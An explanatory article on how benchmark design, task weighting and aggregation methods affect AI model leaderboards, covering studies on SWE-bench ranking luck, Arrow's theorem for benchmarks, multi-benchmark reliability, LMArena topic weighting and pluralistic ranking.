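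Pooling without weights can even reverse a comparison between models. Williams and colleagues report that the rate of replies helping with violent wrongdoing in real traffic fell from 24.9 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 15.9 with GPT-5.4. On OpenAI's challenging prompts, which had caused failures before, the unsafe share rose from 2.1 to 2.9 percent. If a suite had 9,000 random requests and 1,000 of these prompts, the expected pooled failure rate would rise from 0.23 to 0.30 percent. The newer model would appear about 30 percent worse, although its failure rate in real traffic fell by more than a third.

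Weights can't correct for the oversampling in that suite unless someone knows how likely each challenging prompt was to be selected. A developer could build a similar suite that allows weighting by drawing a million requests at random, running the current model on them, and keeping every request that caused a failure along with a random 1,900 of the rest. If there were 100 failures, those requests would each have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of about 526. The suite would give a precise estimate for a new model that fails on the same requests as the old one. But a single new failure among the other 1,900 would raise the estimate by about 5 in 10,000, so the developer should draw more requests like it before relying on the estimate.

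A suite can also include prompts that testers write by hand, but the results from those prompts should be scored separately and left out of the estimated rate.

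## How task variety and weighting affect model rankings

Suppose a suite ranks model A above model B. That order might change if the tester drew new prompts, shortened the suite, or added a third model to the comparison. People call a ranking "stable" when it holds under any one of these changes, even though it may not hold under the others.

| Property | What changes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
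| Repeatability | The tester draws a new sample by the same method | Another 500 tasks put a different model first |
| Subset fidelity | The tester keeps only part of the suite | The short version reverses the top two |
| Insensitivity to irrelevant changes | Something that shouldn't matter, such as which other models are in the table | Adding a weak model reverses two strong ones |

The rank correlations between subsets and full benchmarks measure only subset fidelity.

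The order at the top of a leaderboard often changes when the tasks change. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Two entries tied for first with 79.2 percent. The researchers repeatedly drew random tasks from the benchmark and ranked all the entries on each draw. The two leaders came first in only 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4 percent. The plausible ranks of thirteen entries overlapped, so the researchers placed all thirteen in the top tier. Each draw had only about 268 tasks, so the order probably looks somewhat less stable than it would with 500 new tasks.

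The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be a lucky one. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the leaders' score. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

### Tasks as voters

Zhang and Hardt compare a benchmark with several tasks to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores across tasks. Others use only the order of the models on each task, and usually rank them by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins.

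In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks that have at least three tasks and three models and use only the order on each task. No such benchmark can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of task rankings.
- If A is ahead of B on every task, A is ahead of B in the final ranking.
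- No single task always decides the final ranking.
- The final order of A and B depends only on their order on each task, and not on any other model.

Win rates violate the last condition, as Zhang and Hardt show with nine tasks.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after a fourth joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

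With three models, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each and model 3 has 7. Adding model 4 breaks the tie, even though the original three models keep the same order relative to each other on every task. Model 4 loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six, so model 2 rises to 19 wins and model 1 to 16. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, which doesn't affect the order.)

Average scores avoid this problem, because a model's average doesn't depend on the other models. But they are sensitive to how widely scores vary on each task. If scores on one task range from 10 to 90 percent and scores on another from 70 to 75 percent, the first will largely determine the ranking.

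### Disagreement and sensitivity

For $n$ tasks and $m$ models, Zhang and Hardt's reversed $W$, in which a high value means disagreement, is

$$W = 1-\frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3-m)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is calculated by adding up each model's ranks over all the tasks, subtracting the average total, squaring the differences and summing them. In the nine-task example, the three models' rank totals are 17, 17 and 20, so $\Sigma$ = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and $W$ is 0.96.

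They also measure the most that an irrelevant change can alter the ranking. For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which lowers the scores but should leave the order of the models on that task the same.

Suppose model A scores 90 percent on one set of yes-or-no questions and 70 on another, and model B scores 70 and 80. A leads on average, 80 to 75. If the tester randomizes three quarters of the answers in the first set, the expected scores there fall to 60 for A and 55 for B, and B leads on average, 67.5 to 65. The gap on the first set has shrunk from 20 points to 5, as if the tester had cut that set's weight to a quarter. Zhang and Hardt therefore measure here how much the ranking could change if someone chose the weights to disrupt it.

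GLUE, SuperGLUE and the Open LLM Leaderboard are three of the seven benchmarks with average scores. GLUE and SuperGLUE test language understanding, while the Open LLM Leaderboard mixes mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The search could randomize 99 percent of a task's answers, and sometimes more.

| Benchmark | Models | Task disagreement ($W$) | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model |
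|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Disagreement had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs reversed and 0.77 with the largest change in rank. If these correlations include the artificial benchmarks at the two extremes, as the fitted lines do, they overstate how closely real benchmarks follow the pattern. The Open LLM Leaderboard's figure is high partly because Zhang and Hardt kept only its top 100 models, which are harder to tell apart than a full range of models.

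For the other eleven benchmarks, which use win rates, the researchers took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models that would change the order of that top fifth when added. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50. In more than half of these benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the possible distance. Seven of the eleven had only 26 models, though, so the top fifth was five models and half the distance was only two places.

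When models are ranked by average score, a trade-off between task diversity and ranking stability is almost mathematically unavoidable. If the models rank in the same order on every task, no choice of positive weights can change the overall ranking. The more the rankings differ between tasks, the more the weights matter. They can matter even within a realistic range. When Zhang and Hardt allowed no more than half of any task's answers to be random, so that no task could count more than twice as much as another, 13 percent of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still changed order and one model moved about 45 places.

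A change in task weights is arguably relevant to how models should rank. A tester who wants a score to represent actual use has to choose the weights deliberately. If a model moves up when coding counts for more, the ranking isn't faulty, because the model is better at coding than the models it passed.

### Nine benchmarks instead of one

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about variety. The researchers analyzed 29,923 attempts by AI agents at tasks from nine benchmarks in areas such as web navigation, scientific programming and customer service. They estimated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

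Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. If $V$ is the variance of the models' general ability, $S$ the variance of advantages that are specific to one benchmark, $b$ the number of benchmarks and $E$ the variance from all other errors, then

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V}{V+S/b+E}.$$

If the total number of tasks is fixed, using more benchmarks reduces only $S/b$. The two published figures fit this formula if $V$ = 1, $S$ ≈ 1.06 and $E$ ≈ 0.22. Skill at a particular benchmark would then matter about as much as general skill. With these values, three benchmarks would give a reliability of about 0.64, and no number of benchmarks could raise it above 0.82.

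Adding tasks to a single benchmark helps much less. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Much of the remaining error comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Some models do better with one scaffold and some with another, and most of the benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds. Rankings of specific model-scaffold pairs had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. The leaderboard is therefore more reliable for a company choosing one of those pairs to deploy than for a researcher comparing the models themselves.

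Variety could also save money. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, but the researchers project that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. This projection comes from a statistical model fitted to incomplete data, and the reliability would still be too low to separate close competitors. Many models ranked next to each other had close to an even chance of being in the opposite order.

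The two studies are compatible because they vary different things. Zhang and Hardt compare benchmarks that differ in how much model rankings disagree across tasks, while Hardy and colleagues take the disagreement as given and vary how many benchmarks they sample. In Hardy and colleagues' formula, more disagreement increases $S$ and lowers reliability, as Zhang and Hardt would expect, but sampling more benchmarks averages out models' advantages on particular benchmarks.

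The studies also use different criteria for a good ranking. A benchmark of one task copied a hundred times is perfectly stable by Zhang and Hardt's measure, since no reweighting can change its ranking. But it's a poor measure of general ability, because another task might produce a different ranking. A suite of nine varied benchmarks is more sensitive to the weights but better predicts how the models will do on a tenth.

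#### Why more tasks don't always help

In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) also argues that adding similar tasks doesn't make a leader's advantage more convincing. Oh compared pairs of top models on ten leaderboards, ranging from language to video generation and time-series forecasting. In each pair, the model with the better average had to pass three tests. It had to have an average lead greater than a fifth of the lead's standard deviation across tasks, win on more than 60 percent of the tasks, and stay ahead without the fifth of the tasks most favorable to it. Depending on the leaderboard, 39 to 75 percent of the pairs failed at least one test.

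On MMLU, the failure rates were about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57. This is not very surprising, because all three tests concern the pattern of results rather than the sampling error. If a model truly wins on 55 percent of subjects, it will fail the second test with 57 subjects or with 5,000, although the larger sample would give a much more precise estimate of its average lead. A pair of models that fails Oh's tests may therefore still rank in the same order when the evaluation is repeated, and the failure only counts against the claim that the winner is better at nearly everything.

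In Oh's MMLU results, for a typical pair of models, the one with the higher average won on about 70 percent of the subjects. Giving enough weight to the other 30 percent could reverse their order.

### When majority votes give a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem is less discouraging if the rankings a benchmark combines follow a pattern. The natural alternative to win rates is majority voting on each pair of models, which ranks A above B if A wins on more tasks. A third model can't affect that comparison, but the pairwise results may form a cycle. In the nine-task example, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

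Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, point out that the theorem assumes a method must handle every possible combination of rankings. Majority voting gives a consistent order and satisfies Arrow's other conditions if the rankings have any one of these structures:

- Single-peaked: the models fit along a line so that each voter has a favorite point and ranks models lower the farther they are from it on either side. With three models, this means that one of them never comes last.
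- Group-separable: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every voter puts one group entirely above the other, though not necessarily the same one.
- Distance-restricted: any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The first two require an odd number of voters. In this study the voters are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, but the same mathematics applies to tasks.

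In one case from MMLU's questions on human aging, three versions of GPT rank B, A, C by accuracy; C, A, B by speed; and A, C, B by output length. Accuracy and speed disagree about every pair, but A is never last and the majority order is A, C, B. Disagreement between metrics therefore leads to Arrow's problem only when the rankings lack a common structure.

The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on the 57 MMLU subjects. In 46.5 percent of the combinations, at least one of the conditions held on every subject. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 93.65 percent of the individual cases, compared with 66.64 percent for random rankings. The rate fell to 80.84 percent with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Most of the sets had only three to five models, and larger sets satisfied the conditions less often. When the researchers searched all the models,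 they found at least one group of three in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 51 of the 57 subjects.

If none of the conditions holds, Gordienko and colleagues advise checking the majority result directly, since it may be consistent anyway. If it isn't, one model may still beat every other. If none does, a tester can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, another collection of datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent order and another 21 had a model that beat all the rest.

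Majority voting is a reasonable choice for a leaderboard that uses only rankings, but it doesn't determine how the tasks should be weighted. Each task gets one vote, so a suite with three nearly identical coding tasks gives coding three votes.

### What the prompt mix does to a leaderboard

Changing the weights of a benchmark's prompts can change which model ranks first, but the effect varies by benchmark. In 2024, Ailem and colleagues shuffled each model's results among a benchmark's prompts and found that the real results had more similar patterns across prompts than the shuffled ones, so the prompts were not independent pieces of evidence. They then drew 100,000 random sets of prompt weights. On ANLI, the top two models changed places in about half of them, while on a news-summarization benchmark, reversals occurred in less than 0.01 percent.

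These random weights don't represent different uses of a model, though, because each prompt's weight is essentially independent of the others' and no topic's total weight changes much. With 1,200 prompts and an accuracy near 50 percent, such weights change a score by about 1.4 points, the same as drawing a new random sample. The reversals on ANLI mainly show that the top two models were nearly tied. To find out whether the mix of topics matters, a tester has to change the weight of a whole topic at once.

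Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analyzed 135,634 LMArena votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. They used a language model to describe the topic of each prompt and a clustering program to form 400 small groups, which they then arranged into 53 broader topics.

About 30 percent of the prompts concerned programming and related technical work. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and visitors still picked a winner in 79 percent of those cases. Another 205 asked, in various wordings, how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". Jung and colleagues warn that such repetition can distort the rankings, but the programming share is a much bigger concern. The strawberry question accounts for only 0.15 percent of all votes, or about eight of the roughly 5,100 votes that included an average model.

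Rankings within a topic sometimes differed considerably from the overall ranking.

| Topic | Rank correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front-end programming | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

Three of the eight Claude models were in the top five for data processing, though none was in the overall top 20. The researchers had a language model explain these wins, and its output cited correctness and precision with structured data. MiniMax-M1 came 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Kimi K2 ranked 16 places below its overall position on prompts about political or historical disputes, though its sample was small.

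Some of these differences are due to chance, because each topic has far fewer votes than the whole site. MiniMax-M1's win rate of 82 percent in mathematics has a standard error of about 3 points. Raw win rates also don't account for which opponents a model faced. But chance is unlikely to explain a lead as large as MiniMax-M1's, or the Claude result, which involves three models. The overall ranking would have badly misled a company that mainly wants to process data.

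Two of the most divergent topics are technical, even though technical prompts are common on the site. Reducing the weight of programming as a whole would therefore have a different effect from increasing the weight of data processing. The weights need to be set for topics about as narrow as those on which models differ.

Weighting also cannot correct errors in the votes. When visitors compared a correct and an incorrect response to a mathematics problem with a definite answer, they chose the correct one only 74 percent of the time. Even with a better mix of mathematics prompts, the votes would still measure which answers people like rather than which are correct.

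### Weights that users choose

Jung and colleagues propose letting leaderboard users set the weights, and they built a tool for doing so. A user selects topics, removes irrelevant subtopics, doubles the weight of some topics and reads example prompts. The ranking updates immediately. In effect, the user replaces LMArena's population with one closer to their own. Weighting by traffic share made the same correction in the example of two models and four kinds of request.

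Ten people with experience of AI models tried the tool in 45-minute sessions. One found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen topics than their favorite, Claude Opus. Another, choosing a model to teach mathematics, left out topics too advanced for the students. A third ignored a model's perfect record in one topic because it was based on so few votes. The study shows that people can use such a tool sensibly, but it didn't test whether the models they chose worked better for them.

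Narrower weights make a ranking more relevant but less precise. A user who gives all the weight to one topic may be comparing models on fewer than 200 votes each, and the order of close competitors will then be mostly due to chance. It helps to add related topics, as one participant did, and it would also help to show standard errors next to the ranks.

Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organization's biases. If the ranking updates instantly, users may also be tempted to adjust the weights until their favorite comes first. It is safer to write down the weights before looking at any results, using each task type's share of a log of real requests if there is one. The user can then vary the weights within plausible limits, and if the same model stays first, their exact values hardly matter.

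### Preserving disagreement in a shorter suite

A suite's designers may not know who will use it, so they can't choose task weights to suit those users. When they shorten the suite, they can at least try to keep differences between the tasks' model rankings visible. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues treat each task or metric as a ranking of the models and define two ways a subset can represent the full set.

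Positional representation keeps a model's high rankings from being lost when tasks are removed from a suite. The designer chooses a group size $g$. For every cutoff, such as the top ten, any model that ranks within the cutoff on $c$ of the original tasks must also do so on at least $\lfloor c/g\rfloor$ tasks in the subset. If $g$ = 10, a model that ranks first on 23 of 100 tasks must rank first on at least two tasks in the subset.

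Positional proportionality also prevents overrepresentation by requiring that the share of tasks on which a model ranks above any cutoff differ by at most $\epsilon$ between the subset and the full set. If a model comes first on 20 percent of the original tasks and $\epsilon$ is 4 percentage points, it must come first on 16 to 24 percent of the subset. Any scoring rule that gives between 0 and 1 points for each rank then gives each model an average score within $\epsilon$ of its original average.

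Procaccia and colleagues found subsets of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, that were smaller than the official 24-task short version and met stricter versions of both standards. Their general formula for proportionality is less helpful because, with 120 models and an $\epsilon$ of 10 points, it guarantees a suitable subset of about 548 tasks, when only 141 were available. Designers therefore need to search their own data, as the researchers did, and repeat the search from time to time, because the guarantees cover only the models already in the table.

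These methods carry over any bias in the full set. Positional representation also does not protect groups smaller than $g$. If $g$ is 10 and a model comes first on nine tasks, the subset may include none of them, even if those nine are the only safety tasks in the suite. The required minimum for these nine tasks is still zero if the designer defines safety tasks as their own group. To guarantee that the subset includes safety tasks, the designer would have to add a fixed minimum for them.

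### One ranking for people who disagree

Differences between users can make a single ranking misleading even when the mix of topics is right. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. Sixty percent of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse. LMArena's method, which estimates one quality score per model from votes on pairs, would produce the majority's ranking. Its top three would be the three models the minority likes least.

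The vote percentages alone can't reveal this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population whose votes split the same way on every pair of models, but in which everyone's favorite is a, b or c, so the same top three would suit every user. A leaderboard can tell the two populations apart only if it records which votes came from the same person.

Their proposed standard, local stability, requires that no more than $1/k$ of users prefer any single model outside the top $k$ to every model in it. In the first population, 40 percent of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c, so f belongs in the top three.

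The new method guarantees only that the dissatisfied share is at most about $16/k$ for a selected set of $k$ models, which is no limit at all for sets of 16 or fewer. It did much better than this in experiments based on LMArena data, while the existing method sometimes violated local stability. The number of votes the new method needs from each user grows roughly with $k$, and it assumes that people's preferences are consistent.

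A locally stable list is a better starting point for someone who plans to try several models. It is less useful to someone who will take the first one, since the list doesn't show which users prefer f. A separate ranking would be more informative for a group as distinct as that 40 percent, if the leaderboard has enough of their votes to produce one.
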